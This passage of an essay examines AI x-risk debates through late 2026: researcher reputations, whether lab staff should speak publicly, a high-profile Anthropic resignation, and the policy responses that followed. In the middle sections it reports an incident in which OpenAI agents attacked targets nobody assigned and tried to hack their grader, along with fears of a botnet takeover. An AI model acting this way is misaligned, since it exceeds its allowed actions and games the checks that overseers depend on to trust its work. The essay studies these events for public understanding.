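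A commenter on Casper's post openly dismissed such work. He argued that the people building AI see many researchers of near-term harms as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", and that x-risk researchers would gain respect by keeping their distance from those researchers. He wrote that the x-risk side had already put a fair amount of effort into good relations with them and could simply do less. Casper wanted more allies among critics of AI and the commenter wanted them among its builders, so each may be right about the audience he had in mind.

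Critch noticed a milder form of this pressure. He worried that other effective altruists would see talking to experts in cybersecurity or recommendation algorithms as abandoning x-risk, because those fields hadn't taken it seriously in the past. He thought this view was mistaken, because he expected people in those fields to become easier to persuade as AI became more frightening.

Even work on dangerous AI may not be accepted as alignment research. In one discussion, a MIRI researcher counted keeping a hostile AI too limited to kill anyone as alignment research. Another participant found it "sad" to call that alignment, since the AI would still want people dead. The MIRI researcher answered that the field should judge methods by whether they lead to good outcomes. He added that x-risk was now a mainstream concern, so there was less need to sell it and more need to direct talent to the most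 important problems, which is nearly the opposite of the situation that produced the neutral name.

All this evidence comes from remarks by a few people, mostly on forums where bluntness is normal. Still, it suggests that a researcher who works on both x-risk and other harms could lose the respect of conference reviewers, who may doubt the motive for the x-risk work, and of x-risk colleagues, who may doubt the importance of the rest.

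### Should company researchers speak publicly?

X-risk researchers at frontier companies are also judged on whether they say publicly what they think of the race their employer is in. In 2025 two writers on LessWrong argued that staff who would prefer a ban on building superintelligence should say so openly. They wanted the community to praise people who joined a company and spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet. Outsiders can't tell a silent employee who hopes to reduce the risk from one who likes the salary. Politicians who hear about the danger also ask whether the experts support stopping.

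A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought a ban was unlikely and that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues. Senior managers might start to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He preferred to make the case inside the company, for example in a memo. In his experience, large companies expect employees to be careful when they talk to the press, and those who aren't may lose permission to give interviews.

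Soares replied that researchers interviewed about their work could at least mention in passing that the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better. He argued that companies use alignment research to justify carrying on, so a cheerful interview about technical progress misleads people if the researcher privately thinks the race is reckless. He thought that if a company withdrew permission to speak over such a remark, its researchers could probably do more good elsewhere.

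Employees described very different risks. Someone who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable said he regularly called the industry reckless inside the company and didn't find that it hurt him socially. A former OpenAI employee remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in hindsight often couldn't find anything concrete that had been worth fearing.

The proposal would also use reputation to put pressure on people, and one critic called it an attempted threat. A co-author compared the pressure to the dirty looks people give someone who takes all the pizza at a conference. But dirty looks matter more from people who might later review your grant application. Another participant warned that, once such a norm existed, researchers would feel pushed to make statements more extreme than their real views. Outsiders would then learn less from those statements, which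 would defeat the proposal's purpose.

Silence became harder to defend as the only safe choice in September 2026, when respected people in the field publicly warned about AI risk. Researchers had resigned with warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed a departing colleague's view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Christiano also said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

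Associating with respected people doesn't protect anyone's job, though. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a month later, and whatever the reason, this will probably make cautious colleagues say less.

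## Which audiences have acted on x-risk warnings?

People can tell a pollster or an interviewer that AI might end humanity without changing what they do. September 2026 is the best test so far of who will act, because company staff, executives, journalists, politicians and the public all heard the same warning within a few days.

### The events of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They made the request cautiously, saying that society "may need the option to buy time", and they didn't ask any company to slow down.

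On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Five days later the posts had 169 million views, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

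Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, which CBS News reported under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

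The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive on the resignation. SmarterArticles lists coverage by the BBC and the Guardian, which also quoted sceptics, and a Vox piece headlined "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". The story also reached the conservative press. Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, reported the next development in The American Conservative on the day it happened.

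In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for improving AI more slowly. One was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

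Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators such as METR work inside it with employee-level access, as supervisors do at some banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators, and Amodei said that pacing progress did not mean halting model training.

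*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman posted within hours that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". SmarterArticles adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the attack on the race but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning at the time, and a leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that preserves the companies' ranking.

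President Trump had rejected the idea by the end of the weekend, and on 14 September he attacked it in a burst of posts. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was that AI would take over and destroy the world, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with climate change and the Russia investigation. Trump also asked why AI bosses would ever want regulation, as Stan (2026) noted in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

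On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would enforce the ban, and work on other advanced AI would pause until the agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

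The bill may not have been a response to Coxon. SmarterArticles dates the bill's first announcement to 3 September, five days before he resigned.

Six days after the unveiling, Trump met with the heads of the largest AI companies and produced his own pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), which is almost the same name as that of the technology Sanders wants to ban.

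### Why this resignation spread

Researchers had resigned with warnings before, and far fewer people noticed. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026), a HuffPost Greece article, lists nine others who had left AI companies. Jan Leike was much better known than Coxon when he left OpenAI in May 2024. Yet paddo reports that Coxon's posts had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which would give Leike about 6 million. So fame can't explain the difference, and the message was not new either.

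Two days after Coxon's resignation, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, published *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Lambert (2026) argues that the warning caught on when earlier ones had not because people outside the industry could now see what AI was doing. His examples are the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. News of that result broke on the day Coxon resigned. Lambert thinks fear then spread because it is the simplest story and the hardest to look away from.

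Coxon had also arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and Lambert suspects he asked safety groups to spread the word that morning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI with a similar warning, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and he doubts anyone involved expected it to go so far.

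Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to an organised group of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and that the group orchestrated the publicity. Goertzel, an AI researcher, accepts that the fear seems heartfelt. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and his podcast co-hosts went further, suggesting that the whole backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

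Goertzel may be right about Coxon's past but wrong about why the posts spread. If people who resign normally tip off a newspaper and alert their allies, as Lambert says, this probably also happened with some of the resignations that nobody remembers, so it can't explain why one case got so much more attention than the rest. Visible advances are a more likely explanation because they were new. *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026) also begins its account of the week with the Navier–Stokes news.

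Another difference was that nobody at the top of Anthropic denied what Coxon said. Colleagues called his posts "broadly accurate", and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, which paddo treats as the most important part of the story. OpenAI gave Leike no comparable support. A journalist covering a whistleblower usually has to print the company's denial beside the accusation, which lets readers suspend judgement. In Coxon's case, Anthropic's own alignment lead had supplied the most alarming number.

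All of this reasoning rests on a single event. If visible advances were the main cause, news of the next well-placed resignation should spread about as far, but if the surprise of hearing insiders agree mattered more, it should spread less.

### Does an insider persuade more than research?

Coxon's posts and Hubinger's personal estimate of 10% reached far more people than a paper on alignment could, although the posts contained no experiment. Most readers can judge whether somebody who has just given up a well-paid job is frightened, even if they can't judge whether a test for deception in a language model is any good.

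But sincere insiders can still be wrong. Lambert says many employees of frontier companies hold views like Coxon's, but he thinks many employees are out of touch. His friends outside the companies agree that people inside them operate with "a religious energy", which he expects to distort their forecasts. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes biological risks and attacks on infrastructure seriously. He also expects human bottlenecks and AI's weakness at some kinds of reasoning to slow AI's work on itself.

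Research seems to have mattered more to people who had to make decisions. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, so the resignation may well have determined the date. But the reasons he gave were the acceleration inside AI companies and the Hugging Face break-in, for which he cited METR's investigation. His main commitment was to let organisations like METR in. His account of his own motives isn't conclusive, but it is hard to see how he could have written that essay based only on a colleague's alarm.

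An insider's warning is also easier to attack than an experimental result, because critics can target the insider personally instead of disputing the evidence. Lambert reports that within two days people were using details of Coxon's social media account against him, and Goertzel was soon writing about Coxon's earlier associations.

Nobody has directly compared insiders with outsiders. The evidence so far suggests that insiders are much better at getting attention, but it is unknown whether they change more minds per reader.

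### What lasted to December 2026

Some company staff did more than sign a cautious statement. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that several had endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill under their own names. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Short of resigning, an employee can hardly show concern in a riskier way than by backing a law that would ban what the employer is trying to build, but few did so.

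Executives have produced one concrete change and many proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a possible law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei simply asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

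On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The two rivals were discussing how to measure a limit, which would have been surprising a year earlier, but they had not agreed on one.

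Executives' other gestures involved less sacrifice than they seemed to. On the day of the White House accord, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. OpenAI also launched a range of more autonomous products that day. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk they can think of, since investors can sue over one they left out.

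Journalists kept working on the subject after the resignation was no longer news. During Altman's keynote that same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such an investigation can do more than repeating Hubinger's number, because it gives regulators and courts something specific to ask about.

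Congress has done very little so far. The writer Claire Berlinski, whom Josh of Arc quotes, predicted in the first week that the uproar would have no effect there. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that couldn't agree on much milder rules, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

The Trump administration's record is more mixed than the president's posts suggest. Trump called the danger a hoax, but later persuaded six companies to accept outside evaluators in principle. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused to cooperate with China, yet Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Both are weak versions of measures Amodei had asked for. The summer's hacking incidents probably prompted them more than any fear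 of extinction did, which suggests that a government can take precautions without believing in the worst case.

Other governments signed declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked on 23 November for a global framework with independent oversight. Only the member states can create such a framework.

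The nonprofits that went to court may have the most forceful plan. On 12 November, Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Whatever the judge decides, executives who talk about extinction now have to consider that a plaintiff may quote them in court. That makes such warnings riskier to make, and therefore slightly better evidence of sincerity than before.

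The general public has acted the least, as far as anyone can measure. AI protests have remained small, and no consumer boycott or mass petition about extinction followed the September warnings.

### Is political will what is missing?

Two months before Coxon resigned, the head of the think tank CeSIA argued that the main obstacle to AI safety was now a lack of political will rather than a lack of ideas. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, published on LessWrong by July 2026, blames low awareness among perhaps 100 to 1,000 influential policymakers. The author estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

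The essay sorts policymakers into four levels. At level 0 they know that serious people are worried, at level 1 they are convinced, at level 2 they push for safety, and at level 3 they push even when it requires some personal sacrifice. The author roughly estimated that at least a third of the policymakers they had met in international forums had not reached level 0. Forty members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the author counted about three at level 3.

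The essay says that the forty were up from a handful in early 2023 and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months. These claims can't both be true of the whole period, because even starting from one member, that rate would have produced more than 100 by the summer of 2026. Interest in Congress was growing, but either more slowly than that or at that rate only recently.

CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for particular terms.

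| Term or subject | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

Other harms appear to have moved officials more than x-risk has, much as they did the public in message tests. At the last G7 summit before the essay, the main AI risk on the agenda was child safety. The ministerial declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but not loss of control.

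But officials may seldom have heard the case for x-risk, because the people who believe it often leave it out. In one international consultation, about ten civil-society organisations wrote a joint submission that named no risks, not even cyberattacks, although most of them had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. They feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own version. At another event, organisers made policymakers sit through a talk by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%, and the essay reports that some were shaken. This one anecdote doesn't prove that bluntness works, but it suggests that campaigners who assume x-risk will sound too weird have often not tested that assumption.

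Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The essay also reports that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and attributes this to a culture that rewards new papers over repeated conversations.

The argument against making more research the priority is that companies use little of what is already known. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 59%. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, and 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. That would be a reduction of 84%, though he has since lowered his estimate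 of the benefit.

The author admits to having "skin in this game", since CeSIA does the kind of work the essay recommends funding. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates must repeat themselves, but a funder could equally conclude that persuasion is a poor investment. And if a company that copied every known good practice would still score only 59%, something besides political will is missing.

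The events of September fit the essay's view of where influence lies. The author had advised against trying to convince Trump directly, arguing that a president's opinion is roughly the average of his advisers'. In September, 169 million views and the agreement of several chief executives did not persuade Trump, while Sacks, whom he listened to, was calling the alarm manufactured. But more advocates would not necessarily have helped, because the essay's remedy works only on officials who haven't yet heard the arguments, and Sacks had heard and rejected them.

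Political will and research also depend on each other more than the essay's title implies. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn from them how to control later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spend it on alignment. If he is right, a government that forced a slowdown would need more alignment research than the world has now, and need it quickly.
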